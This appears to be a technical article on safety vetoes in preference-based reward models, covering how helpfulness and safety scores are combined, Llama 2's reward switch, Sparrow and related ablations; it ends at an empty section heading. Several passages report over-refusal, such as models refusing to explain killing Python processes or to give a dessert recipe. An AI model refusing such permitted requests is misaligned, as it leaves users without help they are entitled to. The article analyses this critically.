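# Safety vetoes in preference-based reward models and their effect on helpfulness

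## What a safety veto is and how its effect is measured

A safety veto is a rule in the training of a language model that stops a high helpfulness score from making up for an unsafe answer. Companies that build chat models want answers that help the user and follow written safety rules, but on some requests these aims conflict. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), gives the example of a user asking what battery, wiring and current are needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. A full answer would help a fireworks crew and a bomb-maker equally. Training scores each answer on both helpfulness and safety. If the two scores are simply added, a high enough helpfulness score outweighs the harm. A veto prevents this by cancelling, capping or replacing the helpfulness score when an answer is unsafe.

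### From comparisons to a score

The numbers usually come from a reward model. People, or another AI, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model, typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to predict these picks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard formula, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

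$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first answer scores one point higher than the second, there is a 73% chance that the judge prefers it; with a three-point lead, the chance is 95%. Fitting the model minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons.

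Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the preferences and the best model unchanged. But a veto rule like "cancel the reward if safety is below 0.5" needs a scale on which 0.5 means the same thing for every prompt, and comparisons alone do not supply one. A veto therefore needs something else to fix the safety scale, such as calibration against labelled examples or a guard model (a classifier that labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe).

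A single reward model can be trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons so that it learns to balance them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tried this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, using 54 small reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. One of their tests was XSTest, which contains prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. The harmlessness-only models ranked the proper answer above the refusal in 5.76% of these pairs, where chance would give 50%, so they had learned something close to "refusing is better". The helpfulness-only models got 91.36% and the mixed ones 63.91%. On prompts that deserved a refusal, the mixed models were right 86.08% of the time, against 98.67% for the harmlessness-only ones. All of these models belong to the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and are far smaller than current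 chat models, so the exact figures will not carry over. The results still give a reason to keep separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which requires deciding how to combine them.

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and normalizes each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

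Left to chase the reward alone, a model degenerates. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. The usual remedy is to charge the model for drifting away from its starting point, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

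where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their probabilities for answers are, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. According to Lambert, most training on human feedback still uses this KL penalty in 2026, though many teams that train reasoning models have dropped it.

### One question, three answers

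Suppose the model answers the pyrotechnics question in three ways. The full answer gives the currents and resistances. The partial answer explains which standards apply and how certified firing systems work, but omits the dangerous figures. The third is a plain refusal. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety a weight of 0.2. The gate returns the helpfulness score if safety is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

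| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Gate at 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, unsafe | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.74** | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Partial, safe | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 | **0.60** | **0.57** |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the sum, the unsafe answer scores higher because its extra 0.3 of helpfulness raises its score by 0.24, while its missing 0.85 of safety lowers it by only 0.17. Under the gate and the product, the partial answer scores much higher.

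The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are a poor choice for this table. With a helpfulness weight between 0.09 and about 0.74, the partial answer ranks first, and below 0.09 the refusal does. But scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no upper limit, so under any fixed weights a high enough helpfulness score can still offset a low safety score. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) adds that a sum cannot distinguish one very low score from several slightly low ones.

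The same worry arises outside chat safety. In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a system that offers emotional support. They moved away from a plain sum because a good reading of the user's feelings can mask a poor choice of how to respond. A sum can also be sensitive to its weights. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies models that read images, describes a sum with separate terms for safety and for refusing harmless requests. When the two weights were nearly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and answering unsafely.

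A group of samples may not include a partial answer, either because the model never learned to write one or by chance. The refusal then scores higher than the unsafe answer under both the gate (0.1 against 0) and the product (0.10 against 0.09), but the unsafe answer still scores higher under the sum.

Neither veto contains a rule about refusing. Whether training makes a refusal more or less common depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. With all three answers present, the average reward under the gate is 0.23, so the refusal is below average and becomes rarer. Without the partial answer, the average drops to 0.05, so the same refusal, with the same score, is above average and becomes more common. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which turns any two unequal rewards in a group of two into +1 and −1, so the refusal's lead of 0.01 under the product pushes training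 towards refusal as hard as its lead of 0.1 under the gate. How much a veto reduces helpfulness therefore depends heavily on whether the model can already produce an answer that is both safe and useful.

When every answer in a group is unsafe, the hard gate causes a different problem. It gives them all zero, so no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes the same problem with a gate that gives bonuses only when an answer is correct. It recommends a smooth gate, which still provides a graded incentive towards correctness, and warns that aggressive gating on a very hard task leaves the model with no way to start learning.

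### The forms a veto can take

Designers have built the same idea in several ways.

- A switch scores unsafe answers by a different rule: Meta's Llama 2 fell back on a safety reward model, while *SafeSearch* (2025), on language models that search the web, gives an unsafe answer a fixed negative number and a safe one its helpfulness score.
- A cap puts a ceiling on the reward of an unsafe answer, however well that answer serves the user.
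- A product multiplies helpfulness by safety, as Yuan and colleagues do, so that a safety score of zero wipes out the reward and a middling one shrinks it.
- A constraint asks for the most helpful model whose safety stays above some floor $\tau$, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts into practice by subtracting $\lambda \cdot \max(0, \tau - r_{\text{safe}})$ from the helpfulness reward, with a large $\lambda$.
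- A filter on the training data removes unsafe answers from the examples before the model trains on them.

The distinctions between these are not sharp. With a fixed $\lambda$, the constraint is a sum whose safety term drops out above the floor, and a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh that term. A product is stricter because, if every factor lies between 0 and 1, the result can never exceed the smallest factor. Ren and colleagues use this property, but they multiply only the scores they regard as critical and average the others, because a product of many noisy scores makes training unstable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a milder method, in which each point of harmlessness lost below a threshold counts double and further gains above it count for less and less. This is a soft veto at most, since it penalizes harm more heavily but still allows the penalty to be outweighed.

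### Why a veto in the reward is not a ban on the output

A veto changes what an unsafe answer earns during training. The finished model can still write one. How often it does so has a neat answer in the ideal case, because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive. Written as the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, it reads

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

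The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best attainable model is the starting model with every answer reweighted by its reward. If a veto subtracts $P$ from the reward of unsafe answers and leaves safe ones unchanged, $Z(x)$ cancels out of the comparison, and the veto multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by $\exp(-P/\beta)$, which can be tiny but is never zero for a finite penalty.

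Suppose a model would answer a prompt unsafely 10% of the time without the veto, and the penalty is one point. With $\beta = 0.2$, the value Maura-Rivero and colleagues used in their training runs, the penalty multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, so the model answers unsafely about once in 1,340 tries. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, and the model answers unsafely about once in 198,000 tries. A service that received a million such prompts a day would give about 750 unsafe answers a day in the first case and five in the second.

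The veto may also take away less than one point, because a gate that sets the reward to zero removes only the helpfulness the answer would have scored. If the starting model produces each of the three answers a third of the time and $\beta$ stays at 0.2, the ideal model gives the unsafe answer 55% of the time under the weighted sum, 7.6% under the product and 4.4% under the gate. If the starting model produces only the unsafe answer and the refusal, half the time each, the gate lowers the unsafe share to 38% and the product lowers it to 49%, so the product hardly acts as a veto. Scoring the unsafe answer at −1 instead of 0, as a switch with a fixed negative score would, lowers its share to 0.4%.

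These figures show only orders of magnitude and do not predict the results of a real run. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the formula as an idealised form of this training, and GRPO's rescaling within each group changes the effective size of every reward. In the formula, removing the KL penalty takes the factor to zero, but a real run still covers a limited number of prompts and relies on a safety judge that makes mistakes.

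An actual ban works directly on the model's output probabilities. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution is $\pi_0(x)\,b(x)/Z$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $b(x)$ is 0 for a text that contains a curse and 1 for any other (the paper swaps these two values by mistake), and $Z$ is the normalizing constant. Cursing then has probability zero, and all other texts keep their relative frequencies. The simplest way to sample from this target is to check each finished answer, discard it if it contains a curse, and sample again. This method also depends on the checker's accuracy, but it does not depend on how much reward the harmful text might have earned.

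### Measuring safety and helpfulness

The experiments repeatedly use three measures. Safety compliance is the share of answers that follow the safety rules, according to a judge. The helpfulness score measures how well an answer serves the user, and it may come from a reward model, a judge with a grading scale or a win rate against another model. Over-refusal is the refusal of requests that the model could have answered safely. Without this measure, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. Lambert recalls that Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused to explain how to kill all Python processes on a server, on the grounds that it should not recommend harming processes. Lambert attributes such cases to deployment settings as well as training.

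Some win rates leave out ties, so they need to be checked for this. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that, on harmlessness, a judge model preferred their system to a plain sum in 75% of cases. That figure excludes the 55% of comparisons that ended in a tie. Counting each tie as half a win gives 61%.

Averaging helpfulness over safe answers only can make a less safe model look more helpful, because the average covers a different set of prompts for each model. Yuan and colleagues average this way, on a scale from 1 (no value, for example a flat refusal) to 4 (a full answer), which sensibly avoids giving a model credit for unsafe answers, such as instructions for making a bomb. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely, with an average score of 3.5, and refuses the other 20, scoring 1 on each. Its helpfulness is 3.0. A second model is the same except that it gives full, unsafe answers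 to those 20 prompts. Those answers are left out of the average, so its helpfulness is 3.5, even though its safety compliance is 80%, compared with 100% for the first model.

The conditional score can also mislead in the opposite direction. A veto that turns the second model into the first appears to lower helpfulness by half a point, although no user has lost a safe answer. If unsafe answers counted as zero, the first model would score 3.0 and the second 2.8. Yuan and colleagues report safety compliance next to the conditional score, so a careful reader can spot the problem. They also asked human reviewers which of two answers better balanced being helpful and avoiding harm.

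### Four ablations that are easy to confuse

Researchers find out what a veto contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of the method, keep the rest fixed and train again. Papers use "ablation" for at least four different experiments on vetoes.

Removing the veto while keeping everything else measures how much the full method depends on it. Replacing the veto with a sum keeps a safety signal in the reward and changes only how it combines with helpfulness, so it tests whether the veto does better than an ordinary penalty. The two tests can give very different results, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues found with a model of 2 billion parameters. Their full method scored 0.52 on helpfulness against a plain sum, where 0.5 means no difference, so going back to the sum would have barely changed helpfulness. When they removed only the steeper penalty for low harmlessness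 and kept the flattening of high scores, helpfulness fell to 0.27 and harmlessness fell from 0.61 to 0.57. They attributed the loss to evasive answers. It is odd that a milder penalty would make a model more evasive, and one small model is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, anyone who read the second result as a comparison between the veto and a sum would greatly overstate the veto's benefit to helpfulness.

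To isolate the effect of replacing a veto with another rule, the safety judge must also stay the same. Otherwise, gains from a better judge could be mistaken for gains from a better rule. For example, *ShieldVLA* (2026), which studies robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, keeps the trained safety critic fixed and replaces the gate with a penalty based on that critic.

A different experiment keeps the veto but removes the helpfulness part of the reward, and with it the model's reason to do anything other than refuse. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), which studies models that work behind an output filter, reports a version whose reward came from the guard model alone. The smallest model refused nearly everything, but the guard-only reward performed best on the mid-sized models, so removing the helpfulness part risks collapse into refusal but does not always cause it.

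Finally, one can change when the veto applies by moving its threshold or choosing which prompts it covers. *Pragma-VL* (2026) varies the weights by query, so that only helpfulness counts on completely harmless queries, only harmlessness counts on the most harmful ones, and a mixture counts in between. Such small changes can matter as much as the choice of veto. In the three-answer example, raising the gate from 0.5 to 0.96 would disqualify the partial answer, whose safety score is 0.95, and leave the refusal as the only answer that receives any reward.

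## How Llama 2 switched between a safety and a helpfulness reward model

Meta trained Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models, with one reward model for safety, another for helpfulness, and a rule that determines which of them scores each answer. Anthropic and DeepMind had both handled the conflict between these goals in simpler ways a year earlier.

### Anthropic's single model and DeepMind's Sparrow

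In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained one reward model on both. For helpfulness, Anthropic's crowdworkers asked a language model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer.

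Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons or mainly on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. Training on a mixture worked, and larger reward models did better on both kinds at once and depended less on the exact proportions. Language models trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained against the mixed reward model. The workers always continued with the more harmful answer, so the harmlessness conversations got worse as they went on, which Bai and colleagues thought was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

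*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind question-answering system with 23 written rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule, and a separate preference model estimates how much people like the answer. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind averaged the rule scores, rescaled that average and the preference score to comparable ranges, and combined them in a weighted sum with no veto.

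DeepMind also used the two models to choose among several finished answers, and here it multiplied:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma\big(R_{\text{pref}} - \bar R_{\text{pref}}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule}_i}\Big)^{1/n}$$

$R_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score, $\bar R_{\text{pref}}$ is its average on a validation set, and $R_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule $i$. The $n$-th root greatly weakens the veto that multiplying the rule scores would otherwise create. Suppose all 23 rules enter the product, and an answer follows all but one, which it almost certainly breaks, with a score of 0.01. The rule factor is then $0.01^{1/23}$, or about 0.82, so the answer loses about 18% of its score. A moderately higher preference score can make up for that loss.

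Glaese and colleagues tested what the rule score adds. Training on the preference score alone greatly increased how often raters preferred the model's answers to those of a prompted baseline, but it also increased rule-breaking when people tried to provoke it. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts. Doing both gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred the model's answers to the baseline's. The final Sparrow model broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. Glaese and colleagues suspect that the preference model caused some of the remaining failures, since many of the raters who supplied its comparisons had never done the rule-rating task and may have picked rule-breaking answers without noticing.

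### Why Meta trained two reward models

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, citing the trade-off that Bai and colleagues had found. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. They judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and in the safety batches they also labelled the answers as safe or unsafe.

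The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each reward model ranked the way the annotators did. The "clear cases" are the pairs in which annotators rated one answer significantly better.

| Reward model | Helpfulness test | Helpfulness, clear cases | Safety test | Safety, clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 94.3 |

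Each model is better than the other at its own task, and Touvron and colleagues take this as a sign that the two aims would interfere with each other in a single model. The evidence for this is uneven. The safety model is 7 points worse at judging helpfulness, so it shouldn't be used for that, but the helpfulness model is only 1.7 points worse at judging safety. That second gap widens to 4.4 points in the clear cases, which probably matter most for a veto.

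The two models' training data also overlapped. Meta included safety comparisons and public datasets in the helpfulness model's training data. It made helpfulness data 10% of the safety model's training data because this improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe. The published comparison includes no Meta model trained to judge both helpfulness and safety, so it does not show how much Meta gained by training two separate models.

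The switch needs a fixed safety scale as well as good rankings, so Meta added a term to the safety model's training that teaches it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Touvron and colleagues did ablate this part of the design. The extra term raised ranking accuracy only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe answers caught at a cut-off of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%, which matters more for a veto.

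### The formula step by step

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta's combined score is

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the reward that the trained model maximises is

$$R(x,y) = \text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c(x,y))\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

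Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw out unsafe answers. For those prompts, an answer's reward is its safety score. For all other prompts, the reward is the helpfulness score, unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case that score is the reward.

The logit of a score $r$ is $\ln\big(r/(1-r)\big)$. A sigmoid first squeezes the reward model's unbounded output into the range from 0 to 1, where a threshold is easy to set. After the switch selects a score, the logit reverses the sigmoid. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.15 becomes −1.73 and 0.98 becomes 3.89. The logit stretches differences near the ends of the scale, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.99 becomes 1.65.

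Whitening subtracts the mean of the scores and divides by their standard deviation, which doesn't change their order. Touvron and colleagues use it to keep training stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty relative to the starting model, $\pi_0$.

That penalty is light, with $\beta$ at 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. At the optimum for $\beta = 0.01$, each unit of whitened reward would multiply the odds of an answer by $e^{100}$, so the penalty would hardly soften the switch. Meta stopped training far short of that optimum, after 200 to 400 rounds, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

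The three invented answers to the pyrotechnics question show what the switch rewards. The refusal's safety score is 0.99 rather than 1 because a sigmoid never reaches 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Logit, untagged prompt | Logit, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, unsafe | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Partial, safe | 0.60 | 0.95 | **0.41** | 2.94 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.99 | −2.20 | **4.60** |

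On an untagged prompt, the switch works as a veto should, and the partial answer wins easily. On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score isn't used, so the refusal ranks first, and the logit greatly widens its 0.04 lead. Only the safety model can then reward useful answers to risky prompts. Meta's guidelines did ask annotators to value some usefulness, since they describe a good answer as one that explains the risks and then adds further information where possible. But if the safety model still scores plain refusals highest, the formula does not correct for that.

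The untagged column is also odd, because the unsafe answer and the refusal tie. The switch replaces an unsafe answer's helpfulness score with its safety score, which is also positive, so a useless answer can score lower than an unsafe one. For example, Meta's appendix includes a refusal to chat about going out for pizza, with a safety score of 0.70 and a helpfulness score of 0.04. On an untagged prompt, that refusal would score 0.04, while an answer with a safety score of 0.14, low enough to trigger the switch, would score 0.14. A fixed penalty below every possible helpfulness score would prevent this, but it would also remove some of the pressure against pointless refusals.

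### What the threshold lets through

Meta reports that the threshold of 0.15 has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its safety test set. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that the threshold flags. At this recall, the threshold misses 450 out of 1,000 unsafe answers. On untagged prompts, those 450 receive their helpfulness score, as safe answers do.

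An answer in the appendix shows how this can happen. A user asks how Ponzi schemes work and how the masterminds set them up, and the answer, which lays out the steps, has a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.98. The reward before whitening is −1.32 if the prompt is tagged and 3.89, close to the top of the scale, if it isn't. Meta would probably have tagged such a prompt, but then the tag, rather than the threshold, would be the reason the safety score was used.

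The safety threshold can also separate answers that most readers would treat alike. Two early versions of Llama 2 wrote insulting jokes for a comedy roast. The first answer scored 0.05 for safety and 0.65 for helpfulness, and the second scored 0.18 and 0.66. On an untagged prompt, the switch would use the safety score for the first answer (0.05) and the helpfulness score for the second (0.66).

Raising the threshold to 0.5 would let the same safety model catch more unsafe answers, 90.4% of those in the same test set. Touvron and colleagues do not give the precision at 0.5, so we don't know how many more false alarms this would cause, but the increase is presumably why they chose 0.15.

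Even at a threshold of 0.15, the precision of 0.89 does not carry over to ordinary prompts. In 18% of Meta's safety comparisons one answer was safe and the other unsafe, and in 35% both were unsafe, so about 44% of all the answers were unsafe. If the test set has the same make-up, the reported precision and recall imply that the threshold flags about 5% of safe answers. If only 1% of answers to untagged prompts are unsafe, and the recall and the share of safe answers flagged stay the same, then out of 10,000 answers the threshold would catch 55 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 530 safe ones. Roughly nine flags in ten would be false alarms. The threshold probably flags fewer safe answers than this, because a safe answer about cooking is easier to recognise than a safe answer to a hostile prompt. Still, each false alarm takes away the reward for a helpful answer, and it is impossible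 to tell from the published precision how often that happened.

### No test of the switch, and the nearest experiment

Touvron and colleagues report no ablation of the switch where they introduce it. In the fine-tuning appendix, they test other parts, including the extra safety term and a margin for strongly preferred answers. In the safety appendix, they examine disagreements between the reward models, the amount of safety data and over-refusal. None of these experiments removes the switch, replaces it with a sum or changes the threshold.

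It is also hard to say how much the switch affected the finished model's behaviour. The formula appears as the reward for PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Meta used late in the process. Up to the fourth of five main versions, Meta used only rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that varied the amount of safety training data. Meta held the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose sharply and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed flat, which Touvron and colleagues attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data.

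Over-refusal did grow, from 0.006% to 0.05% on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, or from one case to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but ask for nothing unsafe, it rose from 15% to 27%, or about 25 more refusals. The model with all the safety data declined to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it took the name for a drug. An average over ordinary prompts can show almost none of this damage because so few of them are borderline.

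The printed examples show a gradual change. With a quarter of the safety data, the model refused to write offensive jokes for the comedy roast but offered gentler ones, and its helpfulness score was 0.48. With half the data, it offered no jokes and its helpfulness score fell to 0.41, while its safety score rose only from 0.91 to 0.94. Asked what a dessert called "sex in a pan" tastes like, the model with no safety data described a spicy Thai dish, which is wrong but harmless, and scored 0.53 on safety. The model with all the data lectured the user about inanimate objects and scored 0.92. Meta's safety model could therefore score a misplaced refusal much higher than a harmless attempt at an answer, which is worrying in a design that relies on that score alone for tagged prompts.

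This experiment provides little evidence about the switch itself. Touvron and colleagues present it as a change to the reinforcement-learning stage, but they cite the recipe for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers and does not use a combined reward. They also scored the results with their own reward models.

A second comparison, closer to the reinforcement-learning stage, is between a version trained in that stage without adversarial prompts and one trained with them. Safety scores were higher with the adversarial prompts, and helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test set did not generally fall. Both sets of scores again came from Meta's reward models, and the comparison varied the choice of prompts.

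Meta also used the safety reward model to filter training data. It generated cautious answers by putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before hostile prompts, then trained Llama 2 to give those answers without the instruction. This sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept a cautious answer only when the safety model scored it above the original, which limited the loss of quality on prompts Llama 2 already handled well.

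### Removing neurons from reward models

If it is hard for one model to score both helpfulness and safety, a conflict between the two should be visible inside it. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for this conflict in their 54 small reward models, trained on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each model, they measured how strongly every neuron activated on the data for that model's aim, set the most active 10% to zero and tested the model again.

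With top neurons removed, helpfulness-only models lost about 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Harmlessness-only models lost about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for each aim hinder the other aim. Models trained on both aims fell 13.12% on harmlessness tasks and 6% on helpfulness tasks when their own top neurons were removed.

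These averages combine tests that moved in opposite directions. On XSTest, where guessing scores 50%, the accuracies changed as follows.

| Reward model | Prompts that deserve a refusal | Prompts that deserve an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness-only | 98.7% → 71.2% | 5.8% → 32.8% |
| Helpfulness-only | 11.5% → 27.5% | 91.4% → 70.1% |
| Mixed | 86.1% → 52.4% | 63.9% → 61.0% |

Every figure moves towards 50%, which suggests that much of the mirroring comes from noisier scores. A model that ranks a refusal above the proper answer 94% of the time will improve on that test if its scores become noisier. Tanwar and Atanasova report that removing the neurons squeezed the scores towards zero. The neurons clearly matter, because removing randomly chosen ones did less harm. But a gain on the opposite aim is weak evidence that a neuron was suppressing that aim.

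Their experiments on shared neurons avoid part of this problem. The top neurons of the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either. Random sets with the same spread across layers overlapped by 30%. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons specific to either aim lowered them by at most 1.2 points. A 50% overlap makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others, which explains some of the difference but not all of it.

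Tanwar and Atanasova then copied activations from the single-aim models into the mixed model. They scored a task +1 if activations from both sources moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.5 for shared neurons, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. This is the best evidence in the study that the two aims compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the average score for shared neurons was −0.04, too close to zero to show much.

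The conflict may also shrink as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed models' accuracy on held-out comparisons trailed the average of the single-aim models by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend. Bai and colleagues, whose models went up to 52 billion parameters, also found that larger reward models handled both aims better.

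### A safety model that reads the rules

Meta's guidelines are encoded in the weights of Llama 2's safety model, so changing them requires new annotations and retraining. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026), Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues built a safety model that takes the written rules as input, along with the conversation and the latest answer. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model is based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and calculates its score from the probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

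To make the model's scores depend on the rules, Jiang and colleagues changed the rules while keeping the conversations the same. A language model wrote a new rule that either prohibited or permitted a given conversation, and the correct label changed to match. They also wrote stricter and looser wordings of the same rule and trained the model to give an answer a lower safety score under the stricter wording. This second step teaches the model degrees of severity, which a reward needs but a safe-or-unsafe classifier does not.

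The gain is mainly on unfamiliar rules. On CoSApien, a benchmark of unusual rule sets, the model reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.946, compared with 0.869 for the next best system. Without the invented rules, its score was 0.815, almost the same as that of the untuned Llama it started from. On BeaverTails, a dataset with familiar categories of harm, the model scored 0.911 and a larger reasoning model scored 0.931.

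The model still applies some safety rules that it hasn't been given. Jiang and colleagues tested it on answers that each broke a single rule, and it flagged 84% of them. When they deleted that rule, the share fell by only 12.5 percentage points, so the model still flagged most of the answers. When they replaced the rule with explicit permission, the share fell by 70.8 points. A company that wants to relax a veto built on this model therefore has to write down what it allows.

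Jiang and colleagues also used the model as a training signal. They multiplied its safety score by a separate helpfulness model's score and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the product. They repeated this with other judges providing the safety score. The averages below cover the five rule sets in their online reinforcement learning results, with safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Safety judge in the reward | Safety | Helpfulness |
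|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 |
| Untuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| Configurable model | 0.81 | 4.80 |

The configurable model scored higher than Llama Guard 3, a standard guard model, on both safety and helpfulness. (Llama Guard's results for two of the rule sets are identical to the last digit, so one of them may be a copying error.) Compared with the untuned Llama, the configurable model scored much higher on helpfulness, but its safety score fell short of perfect by about twice as much, 0.19 against 0.10. Jiang and colleagues call the untuned model overly conservative and rank their own first on a combined score. That score multiplies safety by helpfulness, so a rule-breaking answer counts as zero and never as negative. A developer who cares more about the worst answers could reasonably prefer the untuned judge.

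### Do these results favour separate models?

A safety veto requires a safety score separate from the helpfulness score. It is unclear whether two separately trained models give better scores than one model trained on both aims, and the evidence is weaker than the popularity of the two-model design suggests. Meta's safety model beat its helpfulness model on safety by 1.7 points. Tanwar and Atanasova found real interference, but only in small models, and in one of their two model families it nearly disappeared at the largest size. Jiang and colleagues changed the safety judge but kept the helpfulness model separate throughout, so their training runs do not test whether separation helps.

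The practical argument for a separate safety model is stronger, because people can add new rules to the model, calibrate it on its own and inspect its threshold. Later systems made further use of this separation by taking the safety score from an existing guard model or from a cost model, which learns to score harm from harmlessness comparisons.

Training separate reward models also has drawbacks. The safety model can come to favour refusals, as Meta's did on the dessert question even though its training included some helpfulness data. Harmlessness training also teaches models skills that are useful beyond safety. On tests designed to catch answers that look helpful but don't follow the instruction, Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models clearly beat the helpfulness-only ones, with scores of 74% to 23% on one test.

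The effect of the safety model's tendency to favor refusals depends on the rule that combines the two scores. On a tagged prompt, Llama 2's switch uses only the safety score, so the reward favors refusals too. Multiplying the same two scores would still rank the partial answer first.

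## Safety as a limit in Safe RLHF and its successors

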